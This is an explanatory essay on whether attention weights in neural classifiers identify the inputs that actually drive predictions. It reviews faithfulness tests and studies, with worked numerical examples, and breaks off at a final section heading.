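# When attention weights mislead: what widens and what narrows the gap between attended and decisive inputs in neural classifiers

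## Attention weights and the ways they can mislead

An attention layer is a component of a neural network that takes an input made of many parts, called segments, gives each segment a weight, and passes the weighted sum to the rest of the network. Segments can be the words of a sentence, the patches of a photograph or short stretches of a sound recording. The layer's present form goes back to *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014). Earlier neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and their output got much worse as sentences grew longer. Attention let the network draw on different source words for each word of the translation. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the same idea to image captions, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani,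 Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) built the transformer architecture around it.

Attention weights sometimes identify the parts of the input that produced the output, but they can mislead even in a network whose answers are nearly all correct. They are available with every prediction without extra computation. Because they are never negative and sum to one, they look like shares of responsibility, and many researchers have read them that way. The arithmetic of the layer is enough to show how this reading can be wrong.

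### From segments to an output

Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe a sequence of steps that fits most kinds of attention. The network first turns each of the n segments into a vector, x₁ to xₙ. A focus model then gives each vector a score, e₁ to eₙ, which can be any number, positive or negative. In translation and captioning the score also depends on a query, a vector that reflects what the network has written so far, so the scores change from one output word to the next. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

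αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)]

The exponential function exp is always positive, so no weight is ever exactly zero. Adding one point to a segment's score multiplies its weight, relative to any other segment's, by about 2.7. The layer then adds up the segments in proportion to their weights, and the result is the attended input:

x̃ = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

However many segments there were, the attended input is a single vector of the same length as each of them. A classification model, g, turns it into one number for each possible answer, and another softmax turns those numbers into probabilities:

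p = softmax(g(x̃))

Bahdanau and colleagues computed the score with a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues derived two vectors from each segment, a key for scoring and a value for averaging. Their score is the dot product of the query and key (multiply the matching entries, then add), divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in each. For many queries at once, with queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, their formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. In translation and captioning, the last step receives the previous word and the network's running state as well as the attended input, so some of what shapes the output never passes through the current weights.

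Suppose a network classifies photographs as dogs or cats, and one photograph has three patches showing a dog, grass and sky. Each patch becomes a vector of two numbers. The first is positive for a dog, negative for a cat and zero for anything else, and the second measures brightness.

| Patch | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1.33, 0) |
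| Grass | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0.24) |
| Sky | (0, 3) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0.27) |
| Sum | | | 11.11 | 1.00 | (1.33, 0.51) |

The attended input is (1.33, 0.51). Suppose the classification model ignores brightness and uses the first number as its score for "dog" and the negative of that number for "cat". The final softmax then gives "dog" a probability of 0.93. This answer is right, and because the dog patch has two thirds of the weight, anyone who looked at the weights would correctly conclude that the dog patch produced it.

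### Why people read the weights as an explanation

The designers of these networks themselves linked attention weights to explanation. Bahdanau and colleagues described a weight as reflecting the importance of a source position for the next word, and they plotted the weights as a grid of source words against translated words. Their network translated "European Economic Area" into French as "zone économique européenne". It put its weight on "Area" while producing "zone", skipping two words, and then moved back through the English phrase one word at a time, which is how a bilingual reader would have matched the phrases.

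Xu and colleagues did the same with pictures. Their network represented a photograph as a grid of 14 by 14 patches and computed a new set of 196 weights for each word it wrote. The caption "A woman is throwing a frisbee in a park" therefore has nine maps, one per word, which can be laid over the photograph as patterns of light and dark. They found that the maps agreed very strongly with human intuition, and they used the maps for wrong captions to get an idea of why the network had made its mistakes. Brauwers and Frasincar later put the point more flatly, calling each weight "a direct indication" of how important a segment's vector is relative to the others.

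This reading comes naturally in both tasks because each output word depends on only a few segments of the input. For example, "frisbee" depends on the patches that show the frisbee, and "zone" depends on "Area". *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) treats this sparse dependence as the one key idea on which attention mechanisms rest, and calls it "mostly true" of captioning and translation. An output word can still depend on more than one segment. The French for "the" can be le, la, les or l', and a translator has to look at the following noun to choose. When the network of Bahdanau and colleagues translated "the man" as "l'homme", it drew on both English words to produce the article.

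Under sparse dependence, only a few segments hold the answer, and an accurate network must use them. But it does not have to give them most of the attention weight. The most heavily weighted segments are therefore not necessarily the ones that mattered, even though the attention layer is the part of the network that selects.

If we reverse the scores of the three patches, so that the sky gets 2 and the dog gets 0, the sky's weight becomes 0.67 and the dog's 0.09. The first number of the attended input falls from 1.33 to 0.18. It is still positive, so the network still outputs "dog", but with a probability of only 0.59. If the classification model multiplies that number by ten before using it, the probability rises back to 0.97. The network is then correct and confident even though two thirds of its weight is on the sky patch, which adds nothing to the number that determines the output.

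This can happen because each segment's vector is multiplied by its weight, and the classification model may use only part of the product. A segment with a small weight can therefore affect the answer more than one with a large weight, if its vector contains large values that are relevant to the answer. Training does not rule this out, because the data pair each photograph with the word "dog" or "cat" without marking the patch that justifies the word. Training thus rewards the right answer wherever the weight lies.

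### Two standards for a misleading weight

Attention weights can mislead about which segment determines the correct label, or about which segments a particular model relies on. The segment that determines the label depends on the task and is the same for every model, while the segments a model relies on may change when it is retrained. Weights can match either one without matching the other.

Suppose that in the training photographs every dog stands on grass and every cat sits on a sofa. A model can then learn to answer "dog" whenever there is grass. The grass patch might have a 2 in the position that the classification model uses, and the dog patch a 0. Attention weights of 0.9 on the grass and 0.1 on the dog would pass the reliance standard, because the grass produced the answer, but fail the label standard, because a dog on a sofa is still a dog. These weights would still be useful, because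 they correctly show a user that the model relies on grass to identify dogs.

Suppose a second model carries an 18 for grass instead of a 2, and the weights are swapped, so that the dog has 0.9 and the grass 0.1. The decisive number in the attended input is 1.8 in both models, and they give the same answer with the same probability. But the second model's attention map highlights the dog, where a person would look, while the answer still comes entirely from the grass. These weights pass the label standard but fail the reliance standard, and they are more dangerous than the first model's weights because nothing about them looks wrong.

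In the established terms, an explanation is *faithful* if it reports what the model's output depends on, so weights that pass the reliance standard are faithful. An explanation is *plausible* if it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two, and that this does harm. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

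Jacovi and Goldberg argue from this distinction that researchers testing for faithfulness should not ask people how good an explanation looks or score it against answers people have supplied, because both methods bring in human expectations of what the model ought to do. A close match between attention weights and a hand-drawn box around the dog is therefore evidence on the label standard but only weak evidence of faithfulness. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the nicer-looking explanations coincide with the right answers, even though the highlighted words played no part in producing any of the answers.

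Interventions come closer to testing faithfulness because they change something and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the model developer Guide Labs, defines faithfulness by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires that an explanation's scores predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance. Validity requires that the change be of a kind that training has prepared the model for, because the response to an unfamiliar kind of input may be mere extrapolation. Agreement is easy to check in the example with the reversed scores. Setting the sky's vector to zeros while keeping the weights fixed leaves the probability of "dog" unchanged, although the sky has 0.67 of the weight. Doing the same to the dog's vector, which has only 0.09 of the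 weight, lowers the probability to 0.5. The weights are therefore very poor predictors of these effects.

The two standards agree when a single segment holds all the information about the label. Any accurate model must then depend on that segment, so a model that puts its attention weight elsewhere fails both standards. Pandey and colleagues built an artificial task of this kind, selective dependence classification, in which exactly one unmarked segment determines the label. In ordinary photographs, this information may not be confined to one segment. Many of the dogs stand on grass, for example, so the grass can also help predict the label, and a result on one standard does not transfer to the other.

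Jacovi and Goldberg also advised against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies the model it describes, so it is always possible to find inputs on which the two differ. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. This question is much more useful for attention weights, because the gap between weight and influence is wide in some networks and very small in others.

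### Recurrent encoders and transformers

The kind of network matters for that question, and most of the early evidence comes from recurrent encoders with a single attention layer. A recurrent encoder reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, at each word. A bidirectional encoder also reads the text backwards and joins the two states for each word. The attention layer weights these hidden states, and the classification model receives their weighted sum. A simple text classifier of this kind has one set of weights per prediction, and everything the classification model receives about the text passes through those weights.

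A transformer has no recurrent part. It stacks many layers, and in each layer every position in the text computes its own weights over the positions of the same text, which is called self-attention. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads that learn to score positions differently. The encoder that Vaswani and colleagues described had six layers with eight heads each, and each layer added its input to the result of its attention step.

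Findings on recurrent classifiers do not necessarily apply to transformers. For a sentence of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), the encoder of Vaswani and colleagues computes 6 × 8 × 20 = 960 sets of weights where the recurrent classifier computes one, and it is not obvious which sets to consult or how to combine them. A later layer may make little use of what an earlier head has gathered. Because each layer adds its input back in, information at a position can also reach later layers without any attention weight acting on it. From the second layer on, the vector at each position already combines information from other positions, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on one word. Recurrent encoders also combine information across positions. Bahdanau and colleagues noted that each of their hidden states holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on nearby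 words. But recurrent encoders pass information between neighbouring positions, while any position in a transformer can draw on a distant one in a single step, so the size of the effect in one design is a poor guide to its size in the other.

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the dispute over attention as explanation that began in 2019 and listed the architecture each study had used. Of the 22 studies on their list that tested a model, at least 13 used recurrent networks, alone or with other architectures, and only four tested transformers exclusively. One group of researchers had shown that, when the input is a single text, the attention layer of a recurrent classifier is comparable to a simple gate on each word, and its weights do not explain the model's reasoning. Bibal and colleagues pointed out that this argument does not extend to self-attention.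 They thought further work was needed on how the case of one attention head relates to the case of many.

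## Tests of whether attention weights match the inputs that matter

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute that Bibal and colleagues reviewed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, they argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a model's output, they should rank the words of a text in much the same order as other measures of importance do. A very different set of weights should also produce a different output. They tested both predictions on ten English datasets. Seven were binary classification tasks, such as separating positive from negative film reviews or recognising from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient has diabetes. Two were question-answering sets, and the last was for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main models had a bidirectional recurrent encoder with a single attention layer on top. For comparison,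 they also trained models with an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so no information moves between positions before the attention layer.

### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out scores

A leave-one-out score is the change in the model's output when one word is deleted. A gradient score is the rate at which the output changes with very small changes in the word's input. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients, so their gradient score leaves out any effect a word has by shifting those weights. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by each of the two scores. They compared the attention ranking with each of the other two using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words alike and 0 when they are unrelated.

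With recurrent encoders, the agreement was modest. The average tau between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08, for one class of a task that separates baseball posts from hockey posts, to 0.47, for patients without diabetes. On film reviews it was 0.37. For leave-one-out scores, the average tau ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. With the averaging encoder, agreement with gradients was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84. Part of that agreement is built into the calculation, because when each word's vector depends on that word alone, its gradient score is its attention weight multiplied by a number specific to the word.

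Kendall's tau also has a weakness here, which Jain and Wallace acknowledged. It counts all pairs of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. If 150 of the 179 words in an average film review were irrelevant, about 70 percent of the pairs would contain two irrelevant words, and noise would determine their order. Jain and Wallace answered that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet on nearly every dataset those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This is a good answer, but as they also conceded, attention could still rank the few most important words correctly and order the rest badly.

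### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Their other experiments changed only the attention weights of the trained model. In the permutation test, they computed the hidden states for a text once, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the model had put most of its weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts in which a single word had a large weight.

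The adversarial test used an optimiser to choose the weights instead of choosing them at random. For each text, the optimiser looked for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Jain and Wallace measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that do not overlap. The search often came close to that maximum. For the review above, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01, so a reader would explain the same prediction differently depending on which heat map they saw.

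The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and alternative weights were hard to find in the search. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that indicate diabetes very reliably, so that moving weight off them sharply changes the prediction.

These tests show that different heat maps are compatible with the same output, but not why. One possible reason is that the encoder may give many positions similar hidden states, so moving weight between them hardly changes the attended input. There is also a mathematical reason. A binary classifier of this kind turns the attended input into one number. To leave the output unchanged, the 179 weights of an average film review have to satisfy only two equations, one that keeps this number fixed and one that makes the weights sum to one. The weights can therefore change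 in 177 independent directions without affecting the output, as long as none drops below zero.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to their adversarial search. One of their main objections was that the search chose attention weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the model that computes them. No single trained model had produced these alternative weights, and Jain and Wallace themselves had noted that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce them.

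### Retraining the model

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the models instead. They first fixed all the attention weights at the same value and trained the rest of the model as usual. If a task needs learned attention, performance should drop. On news topics, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and cannot exceed 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. It fell from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts, and from 0.831 to 0.822 on single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset). The drop was larger for full film reviews (the IMDb dataset), from 0.902 to 0.879, and for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they wrote, and they left the news and baseball/hockey datasets out of their later experiments. Tasks differ widely in how much they need learned attention, and scrambling the weights on a task that doesn't need them reveals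 very little about attention in general.

They also trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights were surprisingly stable on the SST sentences. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between copies that it was less impressive that the adversarial search had found very different ones.

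Then they built an adversary of their own: a complete model, trained to match the original model's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. For each text its loss was

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here ŷₐ and ŷ_b are the outputs of the adversary and the original, and αₐ and α_b are their attention weights. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two sets of weights become more different, and a larger λ increases the reward for that difference. The adversary must now use one set of learned parameters for every text, which removes most of the freedom of the earlier search.

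On each of the four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter still found such an adversary, with weights that differed from the original model's by more than 0.4 in Jensen–Shannon divergence and an F1 score that matched the original's. Increasing the divergence further lowered F1 substantially on some datasets and very little on others. For diabetes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 had an F1 score of only 0.690, below that of the model with uniform weights. On the IMDb reviews, an adversary reached 0.691, almost the maximum divergence, and still had an F1 score of 0.888. This loss is small in absolute terms, but it is more than half of the 0.023 advantage that learned weights had over uniform ones. A model can thus be trained to put little attention weight on inputs that it uses.

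Their last experiment passed the weights to a simpler model. This model processes each word without any view of its neighbours, and its outputs are averaged using weights that the researchers impose. If the weights pick out informative words, the simple model should benefit from them. Wiegreffe and Pinter reported these F1 scores:

| Weights imposed on the word-by-word model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
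|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, on every dataset. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones on both film-review datasets. On anemia, it did as well with the adversary's weights as with the originals, but the two sets of weights were more similar on that dataset.

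This is strong evidence that learned weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because the simple model needs words that predict the label by themselves. Suppose the recurrent encoder has carried the meaning of "brilliant" into the hidden state at the next word, "and". An adversary that puts its weight on "and" may then depend on that state. If so, its weights would be faithful, but they would be useless to a model that sees only the word "and".

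### Two meanings of explanation

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles do. For Jain and Wallace, an explanation assigns responsibility for an output, so it has to be faithful, and there can be only one or a few closely related ones. They showed that attention in recurrent classifiers does not meet this requirement on most of their datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "an explanation", and that the existence of another one does not make it false. If an explanation only has to be plausible, alternatives are no objection, and the right test is to ask people whether they find it plausible, which neither paper did. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that exclusivity is a reasonable requirement for a faithful explanation, and their own adversarial models confirmed that attention can fail it. They advised caution to anyone looking in the weights for the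 one true account of a prediction. They also showed that the weights contain real information about which words go with which label, and that Jain and Wallace's per-text search had exaggerated how easily the weights can be manipulated.

### Erasing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored the encoder and treated attention weights only as a ranking of the vectors that enter the attention layer. To erase an item, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. Without rescaling, the weighted sum passed to the classifier would shrink to a size that never occurred in training. They then checked whether the model's decision changed. Three of their four datasets contained product, business or film reviews, and the fourth contained questions sorted by topic. Each dataset had five or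 ten classes. Some of their models had a final attention layer over the sentences of a document, and others had one attention layer over all its words.

The top-ranked item usually mattered more than a randomly chosen one. When erasing only one of the two changed the decision, it was mostly the top item. But in the recurrent models that weighted sentences, neither erasure changed the decision in 84 to 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. Redundancy explains some of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

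Serrano and Smith therefore kept erasing items, from the highest weight downwards, until the decision changed. For several combinations of model, dataset and ranking, the median share of items erased was 1 or very close to it, so at least half of the documents kept their original decision until almost nothing was left. The recurrent models that weighted single words also required erasing very large shares of their inputs, which were often hundreds of words long, so an explanation could run to hundreds of words and be too long to be useful even if it was correct.

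If a decision changes only after many erasures, the attention ranking isn't necessarily wrong, because the decision might depend on hundreds of words. Serrano and Smith therefore compared it with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures to change the decision outnumbered those where the attention ranking needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. Where the gradient ranking needed fewer, a smaller set of words was enough to change the decision than the attention ranking had indicated.

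In models without an encoder, decisions changed after far fewer erasures, and attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did. In the word-level model for Amazon reviews, for example, at most 12.4 percent of documents needed more than half their words erased to change the decision, whichever ranking was used. Serrano and Smith concluded that recurrent encoders spread the signal of a few informative words over many positions. They also pointed out that their method is limited outside classification. In translation, nearly any erasure might change the next word, so a changed decision would mean little.

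### Highly weighted inputs that count against the prediction

An attention weight cannot be negative, so it cannot express that a segment made the prediction less likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. Their test takes the segment x* with the largest explanation score, removes it, and computes

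ΔC = (confidence in the predicted class with x*) − (confidence without x*)

A positive score means that the segment supported the prediction, so removing it should lower the model's confidence and make ΔC positive. If confidence rises instead, Liu and colleagues count a violation. For raw attention weights, they found violations in 31 percent of cases on Yelp reviews, 28 percent on news topics and 40 percent on a set of questions about photographs. The rate would be 50 percent if removal raised or lowered confidence at random. The test records only the direction of the change, so a tiny rise in confidence counts as much as a large one.

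Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced the violations to 2, 3 and 6 percent. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, give the reason this product is a natural choice. To a first approximation, the contribution of the attention weights A to an output g is the sum of each weight times the rate at which the output changes with it:

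g(A) ≈ Σ Aᵢⱼ · ∂g/∂Aᵢⱼ

Someone who reads only the weights has to guess the other factor of each product. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the sign of the gradient, but their figures suggest that its size matters at least as much. Violations were 16, 18 and 27 percent with only the sign, and 15, 7 and 25 percent with only the size. A score that uses only the size can never be negative, so the gain from using size must come from choosing a different top segment that does support the prediction.

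### Known segments and human annotation

All of these tests need some measure of influence to compare the weights with. A researcher who already knows which segment holds the answer doesn't need one and can look directly at where the weight goes. Pandey and colleagues did this in their artificial task by measuring focus accuracy, the share of inputs on which the segment with the answer gets the highest score.

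*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applied a similar idea to a language model that was instructed not to use a certain word. The important parts of such an instruction are known to be "do not" and the forbidden word. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper therefore treats attention as a signal of where information is routed, though the model may not use that information. However, these figures are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behaved differently.

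In natural data, researchers usually have to rely on people to mark the relevant parts. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025), a study of a network that outlines foot ulcers in photographs, shows that agreement with these marks can differ sharply from the results of a test of influence. It compared attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, with Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from gradients. Grad-CAM placed 87 percent of its total score inside the marked ulcers, and attention rollout only 10 percent. The study then removed the highest-scored regions first (deletion) or restored them first to an empty image (insertion), and subtracted the deletion result from the insertion result. Attention rollout scored higher on this measure, at −0.069 against −0.116, and the study concludes that it represents the network's computation more faithfully. But both maps failed the test, because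 a good explanation should have a positive score, with the output recovering quickly in insertion and collapsing quickly in deletion.

### How the yardsticks fail

Gradients and erasure measure different things, and each can mismeasure influence. Suppose a photograph has two patches that clearly show a dog, and either is enough to make the network nearly certain. Removing just one barely changes the prediction, so both get a leave-one-out score of about zero, although removing both would destroy the prediction. The gradients are also close to zero, because a network that is already certain hardly responds to small changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report an earlier comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method makes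 assumptions, since each has to define what it means for an input to be absent. A tau of 0.4 between attention and gradients is therefore weaker evidence against attention than it looks. Jain and Wallace's stronger evidence is that, in their own experiments, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than with attention.

Measures designed specifically for faithfulness disagree too. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the top-ranked segments are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those segments remain. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats these two common measures and a third, infidelity, as conflicting criteria. Infidelity checks whether the scores predict how much the output changes under many different perturbations. One reason for the conflict is that infidelity depends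 on the exact scores, while the other two depend only on which segments are in the top group. As *Noiser* (2025) points out, complete removal treats a segment with a weight of 0.6 and one with 0.1 alike if both are in that group. *Noiser* instead uses softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which blank out part of each word's vector in proportion to the word's score.

The most serious problem is that erasure often violates Madsen and colleagues' validity condition, because a text with missing words or a photograph with black squares is unlike anything in the model's training data. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, calls this a fundamental limitation of such tests and describes a deliberately wrong heat map, Fake-CAM, that scored higher than leading methods on existing measures. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by averaging over three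 ways of removing a segment, which helps only if the three do not share the same fault.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the results of deletion tests depend on how the inputs are removed. They tested heat maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They deleted the highest-scored patches first and averaged the model's confidence as they went, so a lower score is better. When they painted the patches black, a random ranking scored 0.355 and the gradient-based methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, which would suggest that none of the methods was worth using. When they blocked the patches inside the attention computation, so that the model never received them, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best two methods scored 0.336.

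Under this second procedure, attention weights from the last layer scored 0.407, clearly better than random but clearly worse than the best gradient methods. Much of the gap with the gradient methods arose because a gradient can be computed for one class, while attention weights are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient methods over all classes, the best scored 0.403. The classifier was right on only 57 percent of its 116 test scans, so these rankings may not hold for stronger models.

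## Accurate classifiers that attend to the wrong segment

Pandey and colleagues trained three small attention models on artificial data for which the researchers knew the decisive segment. All three models reached 100 percent accuracy but gave their highest attention score to the wrong segment on about a third of the inputs.

### The task and the model

In selective dependence classification, an input is made of m segments, each a vector of d numbers. Pandey and colleagues call such an input a mosaic and generate it in four steps:

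1. Choose one of the m positions at random for the foreground segment.
2. Choose the label y at random from the k classes.
3. Fill the other m − 1 positions with independent draws from a background distribution, D₀, which is the same for every class.
4. Fill the foreground position with a draw from D_y, the distribution that belongs to the chosen class.

In one version each segment is a small photograph. The foreground shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight photographs come from seven other categories. The label depends on the foreground alone:

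y = g*(x_i*)

Here i* is the position of the foreground segment and g* is the true labelling rule. The training data pair each mosaic with its label but do not include i*, so they give the focus model no direct guidance.

Pandey and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers trained on the whole mosaic as one long vector did well on the training data but close to chance on new mosaics. They suggest that this is because the label stays the same when the segments change places, which is hard for a network to learn unless its design guarantees it. An attention model's design does guarantee it, because the model scores every segment with the same function and then adds the segments up.

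Their focus-classify attention model has only a focus model, f, which scores each segment by itself, and a classification model, g:

h(x) = softmax(g(α₁x₁ + … + αₘxₘ)), where α = softmax(f(x₁), …, f(xₘ))

The model has no query, and its basic form has no encoder. In a recurrent classifier, a weight can be misplaced because information has moved between segments, but this cannot happen in the basic model.

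As a formula, focus accuracy, or FT, is

FT = P[ f(foreground) > largest f ]

With nine segments, a focus model that scored them at random would have an FT of 11 percent. Computing FT requires knowing where the foreground is, so it can be used for little besides artificial data. Pandey and colleagues write that a high FT indicates the model truly bases its decision on the foreground, which is somewhat too strong because FT measures only how often the foreground ranks first. In a mosaic of nine, a foreground with 0.12 of the weight can rank first while the background segments share the other 0.88.

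### An example with three segments

The simplest version of the problem uses one number per segment. Each mosaic has three segments. Background segments are 0, and the foreground is +2 for class 1 and −2 for class 2. Suppose the focus model has learned to score a segment x as 2x.

| True class | Segments | Scores | Weights | Attended input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 1.93 |
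| 2 | −2, 0, 0 | −4, 0, 0 | 0.009, 0.495, 0.495 | −0.02 |

The attended input is 1.93 for every mosaic of class 1 and −0.02 for every mosaic of class 2. A classification model that predicts class 1 above a threshold of 1 and class 2 below it is always right. If it multiplies the distance from the threshold by ten before the final softmax, it also always gives the true class a probability above 0.999. Yet for class 2 the foreground gets less than 1 percent of the attention weight, so focus accuracy is only 50 percent if the classes are equally common.

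Pandey and colleagues describe three ways a trained model can end up like this, which they call error modes. They illustrate each with 200 training mosaics of nine segments, where each segment is two numbers so that the result can be plotted in two dimensions.

### One class scored below the background

Pandey and colleagues illustrate the first error mode with three classes. Both the focus model and the classification model are linear, so each output is a weighted sum of its model's inputs. They placed the classes so that a perfect solution exists, in which one focus model ranks every foreground above the background and a classification model can then separate the classes.

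The focus model that training produced ranked classes 1 and 3 above the background, but usually ranked class 2 below it. Each foreground segment appears with eight background segments and is outranked if even one of them scores higher, which can happen even when it scores above the typical background segment. For class 2, the attended input was therefore an average made up largely of background. These averages still fell in a region of their own, and straight boundaries were enough to separate all three classes. Classification accuracy was 100 percent, while focus accuracy was about 67 percent, as expected if the model ranks two of three equally common classes correctly.

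The three-segment example can reproduce this if each segment gets a second number, 1 for a foreground and 0 for a background. Class 1 is then (2, 1), class 2 is (−2, 1) and the background is (0, 0). A focus model that scores each segment by four times its second number gives the foreground a weight of 0.965 in both classes. One that scores each segment by twice its first number gives the weights in the table. Both are perfectly accurate with a suitable classification model, so the training loss and a test on new mosaics give little reason to prefer the one that attends correctly.

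In effect, the model treats class 2 as background. This works because every mosaic contains exactly one foreground segment, so if none of the other foreground classes is present, the segment must belong to class 2. Training took much longer to converge in this illustration than in the other two.

### A focus model that is too simple

In the second error mode, no available focus model could score every foreground segment above every background segment. Pandey and colleagues again used three classes and linear models, but placed the background so that no straight line separated it from the foreground classes. The model still reached 100 percent classification accuracy, with a focus accuracy of about 67 percent.

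The original version of the three-segment example, with one number per segment, has the same defect. A linear score has the form ax + b. Since a must be positive to rank class 1 above the background and negative to rank class 2 above it, at least one class can't rank above the background. A focus model that could compute x² could rank both classes above it, because +2 and −2 would both score higher than 0.

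Pandey and colleagues describe the result as two wrongs righting each other. The classification model learns boundaries between the averages that the faulty weights produce, which may differ from the boundaries between the foreground segments. A more flexible focus model would remove this obstacle but would not prevent the first error mode, where the focus model was already flexible enough.

### A classification model that is too strong

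At the start of training, the focus model gives every segment nearly the same score, so the weights are close to 1/m and the attended input is close to an average of the segments. In the third error mode, the classification model is strong enough to classify inputs correctly from that average. Pandey and colleagues used six classes, a linear focus model and a two-layer classification model, which can learn nonlinear boundaries. A linear focus model could have solved this task too, simply by giving higher scores to segments further to the left on the plot. But the classification model learned to distinguish the averages before the focus model learned this scoring rule. The trained model was again fully accurate, but its focus accuracy was about 70 percent, and for three of the six classes it tended to give more weight to background segments.

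In the three-segment example, equal weights of one third turn +2 and −2 into averages of +0.67 and −0.67, which a threshold at zero separates. With nine segments the averages would be ±0.22, and the same threshold would still separate them. Once the answers are right and confident, the loss is close to zero, so training does very little to push the focus model towards the foreground. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, later examined how far this depends on the choice of loss.

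Pandey and colleagues also noticed that in most cases where a model was accurate but focused on the wrong segment, it spread its weight over several segments. This is expected when a model ranks more than one class below the background. If nearly all of the weight went to a single background segment, those classes would produce almost the same attended input and no classification model could tell them apart, so the foreground must receive some weight. An evenly spread attention map is therefore a reason for suspicion, although a model that ranks only one class below the background can be accurate however concentrated its weights are.

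They believe these three modes, alone or in combination, are the main ways an accurate attention model comes to focus on the wrong segment, but they did not prove that there are no others.

### Relying on what is absent

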